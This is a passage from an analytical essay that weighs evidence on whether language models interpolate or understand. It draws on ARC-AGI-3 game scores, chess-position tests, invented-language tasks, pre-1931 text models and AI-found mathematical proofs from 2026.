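For more than twenty years, this seemed to be a question about an unrecorded fact that only a witness could answer. The answer turned out to be derivable, because a generator of this kind always produces the same numbers from the same starting value. A match is strong evidence because a wrong theory of the generator is very unlikely to produce one. Each seed has 160 bits, so there are about 10^48 possible values. Trying every second of a ten-year period as the starting time takes about 3 × 10^8 attempts, which gives a wrong theory roughly one chance in 5 × 10^39 of reproducing a given seed by accident.

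The data processing inequality doesn't conflict with this, because the seeds contained the information all along. The inequality ignores how hard information is to extract, since it treats every observer as having unlimited time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure for observers with limited time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimizes

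length of the program + bits needed to encode the data with the program's help.

The length of the best program is the data's **epiplexity**, the amount of structure the observer could learn. The remaining bits look random to that observer, and their number is the time-bounded entropy.

A million digits from a good random number generator have almost no epiplexity for an observer without time to discover the generator, even though a tiny program produced them. A million records of expert chess games have much more. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but nobody has time to work out those moves from the rules alone, so a limited player can learn a great deal from the games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

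Computation can therefore create information that is new to a limited observer, which is why model-generated training data can be useful. It can make more of the derivable questions answerable in practice, but it can't help with the coin, because an observer would have the same data in both worlds.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn even its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers want to convey with them.

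In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good enough at statistics to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, praise is an adequate reply. But when an angry bear attacks and A asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

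A version of the identical-corpus argument shows that the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to. On another pair of islands, people could use "coconut" for mangoes and "mango" for coconuts, with everything else arranged so that the messages are the same. The octopus can't know which pair of islands it is listening to, so it couldn't pick out a coconut if one floated past. But if the right reply to a message is itself a message, the same reply is right on both pairs of islands, so not knowing what the words refer to doesn't by itself prevent the octopus from answering in words.

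The bear example is also a weaker objection to models trained on a large corpus. The octopus fails largely because the two castaways had never discussed bears, a case of the missing mass described in the last section. The internet has plenty of advice about bears, and chatbots repeat it competently. But no archive would show which sticks A is holding. If A describes them in the prompt, that description is a new observation. Bender and Koller's argument also concerns form alone, so it applies less clearly to models trained on images or on the results of their own actions.

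### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation of human data was approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that future systems would learn mostly from their own interactions over months or years. These systems' rewards would come from the measurable results of their actions instead of a person's opinion of their plans. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

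They supported this with a historical argument. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. To move beyond these explanations, either system would have had to test its ideas against the world.

Their best numerical example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and reinforcement learning then generated 100 million more. This is good evidence that a system can go far beyond its human data, but AlphaProof's environment was a proof checker, which computes results that anyone could in principle derive from the axioms. AlphaProof is therefore evidence about questions whose answers can be derived, not about unrecorded facts.

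Current models can obtain facts missing from their training data without further training by asking the user, searching for today's news or running an experiment. The clearest measurements of this ability come from a set of computer games.

### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid numbers, letters and familiar symbols, so knowledge of the wider world helps little.

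The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the collection. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the collection only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation published 25 easier games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

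Even a complete archive of the internet wouldn't contain the rules of a private game. Two games can begin with the same picture but differ in what a key does. No method can tell them apart until the player presses that key, but one press may be enough.

The score therefore counts actions. On each completed level, it is

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the model used and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A cap prevents one extremely short solution from dominating the result. Thinking and calculating cost nothing, as long as they don't affect the game. Later levels have more weight: in a game with five levels, the first counts once and the fifth counts five times.

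Suppose people need ten actions for each level of a five-level game, and a model completes only the first three levels, using 20 actions on each. The model scores 25 percent on each of those levels and (1 + 2 + 3) × 25/15 = 10 percent on the game. If it had matched people on those levels, it would have scored 40 percent on the game. A model can therefore score low because it failed to solve levels or because it used more actions than people to solve them. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so 100 percent is not an average human result.

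### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings to find out why two slightly later models still scored below 1 percent. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out a general rule. They also kept mistaking new games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea.

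We would expect these mistakes from a machine that retrieves the nearest stored example and relies on it too much. But a wrong theory can also come from the game itself. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for that theory to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered. Its observations on the first level had fit more than one rule, and it didn't look for an action that would distinguish them.

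Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the private games used to test commercial models. The harness is the software that shows the game to a model and sends the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company, but the provider adapter lets a model use its developer's own memory features.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
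|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. For the later models, the primary source is ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists 100.00 percent for GPT-6.2 on November 17. That list has a single column for the test and doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal reports for the provider adapter, so the 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too. Faisal is also the source of the standard-harness scores for the last three models.

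ARC Prize reports that, with the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. A model that tried actions blindly, or tested one remembered game after another, would have needed far more actions.

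Training may have contributed to the rise. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation warned that developers can generate millions of tasks that resemble a test and train on the solutions. It believed that this had happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. It could have happened here too, though nothing published so far shows it. A model would learn from similar games what to try first, but not what a particular key does in a private game.

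### Keeping what an action revealed

A model can use an observation only while it has a record of it. Bigio and Sanders found that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol lose much of what it had learned. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 40 pictures fit within that limit.

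Their version kept the reasoning and used compaction, summarizing a long conversation and continuing from the summary instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. That result isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.16 percent, which comes from harder, private games.

The data processing inequality helps to interpret the gap between the two harnesses. A model's retained reasoning contains no information about the game beyond what its actions had already revealed, but the model can't use reasoning that has been deleted. Scores on the standard harness therefore partly measure how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize defends this as a fair demand on any future general intelligence, and now publishes scores from both harnesses. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers general-purpose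 settings acceptable if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test.

On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote unusually dense notes. In one game it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of colored mechanisms, the positions of the controls and a plan such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2". Its score on this harness rose from 17.5 percent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning off should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so I suspect that much of the improvement comes from a better record of the game itself.

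Other software goes further and organizes the investigation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which makes a model work in three stages:

1. It decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far.
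3. It uses the program to plan its next actions, then revises the program if the game behaves differently.

With the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games using the standard harness and 95.35 percent using Schema. Part of the difference comes from a second attempt, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

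People design such a harness, so its success may partly reflect their knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the foundation's own tests, one specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. For this reason, the official scores exclude software designed for the test.

The competition tested agents on games that the agents' designers had never seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one agent that used an openly available model and ran without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files, which it can still use when its earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's context window. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The model was not trained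 on the test games, so everything the agent learned about a game was in its files and its current conversation.

For the mechanism claim, this means that a system with fixed parameters isn't limited to what its training data contained. The model's notes contain facts that were never in the corpus, and the model chose the actions that produced them. This is true even if, as a defender of the claim could reply, the model is blending its notes with methods it remembers from training.

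Observations are easy to make in the games. ARC Prize points out that the rules are deterministic and the goals are fixed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one attempt can rule out a hypothesis, and the result is immediate. The clinical trial of Swanson's hypothesis needed 32 patients and several months, and it still did not settle how much fish oil helps.

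## Tests that separate interpolation from understanding

On familiar questions, blending stored answers often gives the same result as applying a compact rule, so we can't tell from a high score which method a model used. To find out, researchers need questions on which the two methods give different answers, as they did for 10 in the earlier example of the five stored squares.

### What each hypothesis predicts

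If a model interpolates, its accuracy should fall toward chance as questions move away from its training data, because even the nearest examples have little to do with them. A model that has learned a rule should stay accurate wherever the rule applies, however unfamiliar the question looks.

Interpolation and understanding should also produce different mistakes. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, 27 + 35 is 63. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10, which it knows from millions of examples. A model that interpolates should often err toward the familiar answer, while one that slips in applying a rule should make more scattered mistakes.

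The prediction for rules needs a qualification, because someone who applies a rule can slip at any step. Their accuracy will fall on questions that take more steps, even if they understand the rule perfectly. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, based a test on this effect.

Suppose we ask which of two people is taller. One way to answer is to remember roughly where each person ranks by height and compare the ranks. Another is to reason step by step through comparisons such as "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl". The first method is more likely to fail when the two people are close in rank, because the remembered ranks are imprecise. The second is more likely to fail when they are far apart, because it takes more steps and each one could introduce an error.

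In the table, each remembered place is typically off by about one position (a standard deviation of 1). Each link in the list works 90 percent of the time, and when a link fails, the answer is a 50/50 guess.

| Places apart in the order | Correct from memory | Correct from the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 77% |

Russin and colleagues found both patterns in the same 40 people. Participants' accuracy rose with distance when they compared items from a seven-item order they had learned, but fell with distance on new items, with the given comparisons in view. The researchers then asked language models to compare real things from memory, such as the populations of countries, and to compare invented people's heights from statements in the prompt. Fifteen of 18 models showed the same two patterns. When models wrote out their reasoning,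 18 of 19 wrote more for the invented people than for the comparisons from memory, and more when the people were farther apart in the height order.

A single model can therefore retrieve one answer from what it has stored and work out another step by step, so whether it interpolates has to be tested separately for each kind of question.

Russin and colleagues also put the two methods in conflict by training a small transformer on data in which one order was very common, then giving it a prompt that reversed that order. Its immediate answers followed the common order and so scored below chance. With enough reasoning steps, it followed the prompt instead.

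### Distance from an unknown corpus

To plot accuracy against distance from the training data, we need to know what the data were, and few developers publish them. Searching the web for a test question is a poor substitute, because the corpus may contain a version that a search could miss, such as a paraphrase, a translation, or a worked solution to a problem with the same structure and different numbers.

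Test questions that leak into the training data make this worse, because even a lookup table can answer them. Suppose 14 percent of a test has leaked, and a model gets all of those questions right but only 60 percent of the others. It scores about 66 percent, and you can't tell from the score alone that about six of those points come from the leak.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for leaks in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They found 13.8 percent of 513 sampled questions on the web with the answer. They also hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked six models to fill it in. By their criteria, 72.5 percent of the attempts showed signs of memorization. That figure surely overstates memorization, because language models can fill in missing words in any text, and a wrong option is often easy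 to guess from the others. The models reproduced wrong options exactly in only 14 percent of cases.

When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 questions to describe the key terms instead of naming them, the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent. The drop is consistent with a reliance on familiar wording, but the rewording also added the step of working out what each description refers to. The evidence is thin because GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed and the study's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7. The study shows that questions from a public exam are on the web, but it doesn't establish how much they raise a model's score.

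Researchers who train a model themselves can control how far the test questions are from the training data. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, with closer relatives sharing more properties. They mixed sentences about these creatures into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, and included one further property for only one creature. The models then gave that property a fairly high probability for the creature's closest relative, and gave lower probabilities to properties of more distant creatures. This difference disappeared when the creatures shared no properties.

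Larger models trained on the same sentences showed this extension less strongly. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the separate facts so quickly that they gain less from learning the categories. Their measurements of how fast models of each size memorized the facts are consistent with this explanation.

Interpolation predicts a smooth decline with distance, but a sensible person's guesses would show the same pattern. Someone who hears that robins have a certain bone will expect it in sparrows more than in whales, and no rule determines whether they are right. To separate the hypotheses, a test needs questions that look unfamiliar but whose answers follow from a known rule.

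### Fifteen hundred chess positions

Chess offers such questions. Its rules are the same in every position, there are roughly 10^43 possible positions, and databases of past games show which ones people have played and written about. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used these databases to estimate how familiar a position is without seeing any model's training data. They assembled 500 positions of each of three kinds:

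- **Common:** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- **Unfamiliar:** positions that result from ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- **Randomly composed:** both kings and up to ten other pieces per side, on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then measured in hundredths of a pawn how much the move worsened the player's position. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

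| Model | Loss: common | Loss: unfamiliar | Loss: random | Illegal: common | Illegal: unfamiliar | Illegal: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 | 2% | 17% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
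| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The GPT rows use moves written as start and target squares, and the other two rows use standard chess notation. The choice of notation changes the figures by a few points but not the pattern.

Every model got worse from left to right. On the randomly composed positions, no GPT model without reasoning beat a player who picked legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves. In common positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost only about a quarter as much as random ones. Interpolation predicts roughly this pattern, including the fall to chance.

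Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules that make a move legal never change. But the positions differ in which of those rules matter. The player to move is in check, meaning that the king is under attack and the next move must deal with it, in 54 percent of the random positions and 0.4 percent of the common ones. Someone who didn't know about check could therefore play through these common openings and almost never break a rule. Depending on the model, positions with check account for 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves in random positions.

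Check doesn't fully explain the increase in illegal moves. In positions without check, every model still made illegal moves more often on the random boards than on the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's rate in standard notation rose from 33 to 52 percent. Something else about the random boards made it harder for the models to apply even the simpler rules.

The comparison between companies used each model's lowest reasoning setting. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the 500 unfamiliar positions. On random boards, it made illegal moves in 22 percent of the positions with check and 0.9 percent of the others. Blending similar positions is a poor explanation for the 0.9 percent rate, since a board with randomly scattered pieces doesn't closely resemble any position from real games.

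Pleiss and colleagues interpret the effect of reasoning differently. They calculate that reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5 percent per 1,000 tokens in common positions and only 3.8 percent in random ones, and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. They divided the total reduction by the number of tokens, in thousands, to get these percentages. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a common position and 17,000 for a random one, so even if it had played every random position perfectly, the reduction per 1,000 tokens would have been only 5.9 percent. The total reductions were much closer, at 77 percent for common positions and 65 percent for random ones.

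Claude's result on random boards also needs a correction. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers hit the limit because Claude had started to reason in prose, against the instructions. They counted these as illegal moves unless the text already contained a legal one. Without those 200 answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves falls from 72 to 54 percent.

#### Do people do any better?

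Human chess experts also depend on familiar positions. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. Masters understand chess despite this fall in performance, so a similar fall can't show that a model lacks understanding.

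Pleiss and colleagues accept this point about the quality of moves, but reply that a person on an unfamiliar board slows down and still follows the rules. They cite a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, both groups took longer but made errors less than 1 percent of the time.

The reply has some merit, but those players had a simplified task and time to look. No person took the models' test, which was to name a move from a line of letters and numbers with almost no time to think. The difference between the models' results without and with reasoning resembles the difference between a glance and a careful look, and the comparison with humans should separate the two as well.

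The positions may also differ in difficulty. Lc0, a chess network that learned by playing against itself, had an average loss of 4 on its best kind of position and 54 on its worst. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity while keeping everything else about the positions the same. The answers they collected, between September 2025 and March 2026, predate the models that learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

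### Changed rules and invented languages

Researchers can also make familiar answers useless by changing the rules. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models ordinary tasks with one condition altered, such as addition in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. GPT-4 usually did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary version. The following year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which takes school math problems from a well-known test and changes the names and numbers. Scores fell, although the problems could be solved the same way. These two studies shaped the debate, but the models they tested are several generations old.

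These tests have the same problem as the chess study. Base 9 appears in print, though rarely, and a model could do moderately well by adapting the few examples it has seen. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) therefore invented languages in which a correct answer resembles almost nothing people have written. They described the rules to the models but gave no sample answers.

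They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without reasoning), collecting 50 answers from each for every task. The Llama model had been trained only to predict the next token, without the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions.

One group of tasks used pairs of letters that hardly ever occur in English. In the first task, the models wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in English. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third tasks should give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the stories, excluding any surrounding comments.

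| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Listing the pairs had a small effect, and telling the models to use them had a very large one, except for Llama. Its stories in the "new language" contained 0.04 percent rare pairs, a rate the researchers could not reliably distinguish from its rate when the prompt only listed the pairs.

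In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. Verbs that appear close together in ordinary text are usually related, so the models moved away from the pattern in their training data.

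The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one, the first language marks the past with *-qw*, the present with *-jx* and the future with *-kz*, while the second uses *-jx* for the past, *-kz* for the present and *-qw* for the future. Copying *-qw* unchanged would turn a past event into a future one. The translation had to follow about 15 such rules at once. Every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model that copied all the endings unchanged would probably beat them too.

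A final task rules that out, because the correct translation consists mostly of digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced the exact translation.

Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have seen the tasks before. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They then used infini-gram to look up the longest matching passage. In 12 attempts at the translation tasks, this method produced a token from the right answer only once, and in the wrong place.

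These results refute what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, named after a phrase Emily Bender and others introduced in 2021. This version holds that everything a model writes follows from which symbols tend to occur near each other. A model has no such pattern to follow when it correctly translates into digits and punctuation.

Interpolation in the broad sense is still a possible explanation, because its defenders can say that the model blends methods instead of sentences. The web is full of ciphers, grammar exercises and instructions of the form "replace this with that", and a model might adapt one of them. The steep drop in performance from letters to digits counts in their favor, since both translations require much the same operations and only the symbols are stranger. But blending methods well enough to apply some 17 new rules together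 without an error is close to following instructions.

### Asking for a discovery from before its time

The most ambitious test trains a model only on data from before a discovery, then checks whether the model can make that discovery. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already suggested asking machines to reproduce famous past insights, and treated success as a strong sign of superintelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same main title.

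The test needs a model trained on no text from after the chosen date. Telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge still gets into its answers, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one of the largest, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

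Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question but don't report asking talkie. They ran a smaller test of whether models of this kind could learn to program. Nothing in the training text describes a digital computer or a programming language. Each prompt contained a few short Python programs as examples, followed by a new problem, which the models had 100 attempts to solve.

They solved some problems, and larger models solved more, but all of them solved far fewer than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the example and changed one plus sign to a minus.

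Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse operations. The right change depends on knowing that decoding undoes encoding, which a reader could learn from old books on ciphers. But changing one character is the smallest possible departure from a stored example, and with 100 attempts a model can guess wrong many times and still succeed. Substituting parts of a stored example would produce the same result, and a leaked solution can't explain it.

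Cutoff dates are hard to enforce, however. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong year. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, along with some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a check of several such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their predictions generally got worse around the cutoff date, as they should, but the check can't rule out leaks. A single footnote on curved space might be enough to spoil a test about general relativity.

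The other problem is the amount of text. Talkie's corpus is less than a hundredth the size of the one Alibaba used for Qwen3, and scanning errors make much of it harder to learn from. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on raw machine transcriptions was 30 percent as efficient as training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a cutoff in 1911 would leave less.

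We would therefore learn little from a failure. A model might fail because it is too small, and nearly all the physicists of 1911, who understood physics, didn't find general relativity either. A success without leaks would be much more informative, though how much more would depend on how much the prompt helped. Part of Einstein's achievement was to see that gravity and acceleration were the right place to look, so a prompt that points there gives the model part of the discovery.

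Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts failure on other grounds in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy distinguishes finding patterns in data, deducing consequences from axioms, and inventing a new hypothesis that would explain the data. Current models do the first well and are quickly mastering the second, but in Zahavy's view they have no mechanism for the third. The main example is general relativity, which is hard to explain as a compression of data because Einstein had so few observations to go on. One clean success on the date-cutoff test would refute Zahavy's argument.

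In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask modern models to solve them. Because this method doesn't rely on old text, they can test the strongest models. But those models were trained on text about the discoveries, so a correct solution may only mean that the model recognized the discovery.

### What would make each side give way

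Many of these results fall between the two predictions. They are easier to interpret if understanding comes in degrees, as Freeborn proposes. On this account, a system understands some aspect of a subject if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains an internal model that captures real regularities. A regularity is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing the data, and if the description predicts better than chance.
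2. Stable links connect the parts of the internal model to the parts of the subject. The correspondence between a network's activity and the squares of an Othello board could be such a link.
3. The system's predictions are reliable because of the internal model, and not because of luck or memorized cases.

A system that has only memorized its data has no understanding, and understanding increases as the system's internal model becomes more compact and covers a wider range of conditions. Choi's definition, by contrast, draws a sharp line between memorizing and knowing. Freeborn expects most real systems to fall between the extremes and calls the typical result in deep learning "fractured understanding", meaning many pieces of knowledge that each work locally, with few general principles uniting them.

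GPT-5's chess fits this description. With moderate reasoning, it applied the rules for moving pieces almost without error on boards unlike any in a real game, yet it broke the rule about check in more than a fifth of the cases where that rule mattered. Blending known positions would not by itself explain its accuracy on the unfamiliar boards, but GPT-5 makes too many errors with check to be said to understand the rules of chess.

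Freeborn developed the account for neural networks in general, and warns that whether language models understand language is a separate question from whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The tests with invented languages mainly address the first question, and those with chess positions mainly address the second.

If understanding is a matter of degree, any score between chance and 100 percent could count as partial understanding, so the claim that a model understands would fit almost any result. To prevent this, people who make that claim would have to specify, before seeing the results, which rule the model has learned and where it applies, just as people who say it interpolates have to fix their measure of distance from the training data.

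Pleiss and colleagues suggest several improvements to their study that would make such a contest possible. They propose comparing common positions with rare ones that could still arise in a game, matched for the number of pieces and legal moves. They also propose giving people the same test. The positions should also match in how often the player is in check, and the models should be able to reason without a time limit.

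If the models' accuracy still fell steadily as positions became rarer, and people's accuracy fell much less, it would be hard to maintain that the models had learned the rules. This evidence would be stronger if the models' illegal moves would have been legal in a similar, better-known position. If the models' accuracy stayed level across all the positions, including those that defenders of interpolation had agreed beforehand were far from any recorded game, those defenders would have to give up the claim for chess or admit that their measure of distance had the rules built into it.

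## New mathematical proofs as evidence

In a test with a cutoff date, a model has to repeat an old discovery, so testers must keep the answer out of its training data. Open problems in mathematics don't require this, because nobody has solved them yet. Solving one requires no new observations either, because a proof, like the source of the encryption seeds, follows from what is already on record. A proof checker, such as the widely used program Lean, can then confirm the result. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

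A problem may be listed as open even though a solution has already been published. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. The First Proof challenge avoided this by using ten research problems whose contributors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that without expert review, it is hard to establish whether an answer to such a problem is correct.

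### The record of 2026

The earlier gains were mostly small. In 2025, mathematicians gave 67 problems to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36.

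In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude. The conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, a measure of how the map stretches space, then it never sends two points to the same place. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three points land in the same place (Fortune, 2026), which anyone can check with algebra software.

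On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent.

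On November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

In six papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample. OpenAI also argues in the papers that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

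The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Almost all of them came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, while Alpöge's expertise played a major role in many rounds of work with Claude. A person who keeps guiding a search gives the model information about where to look.

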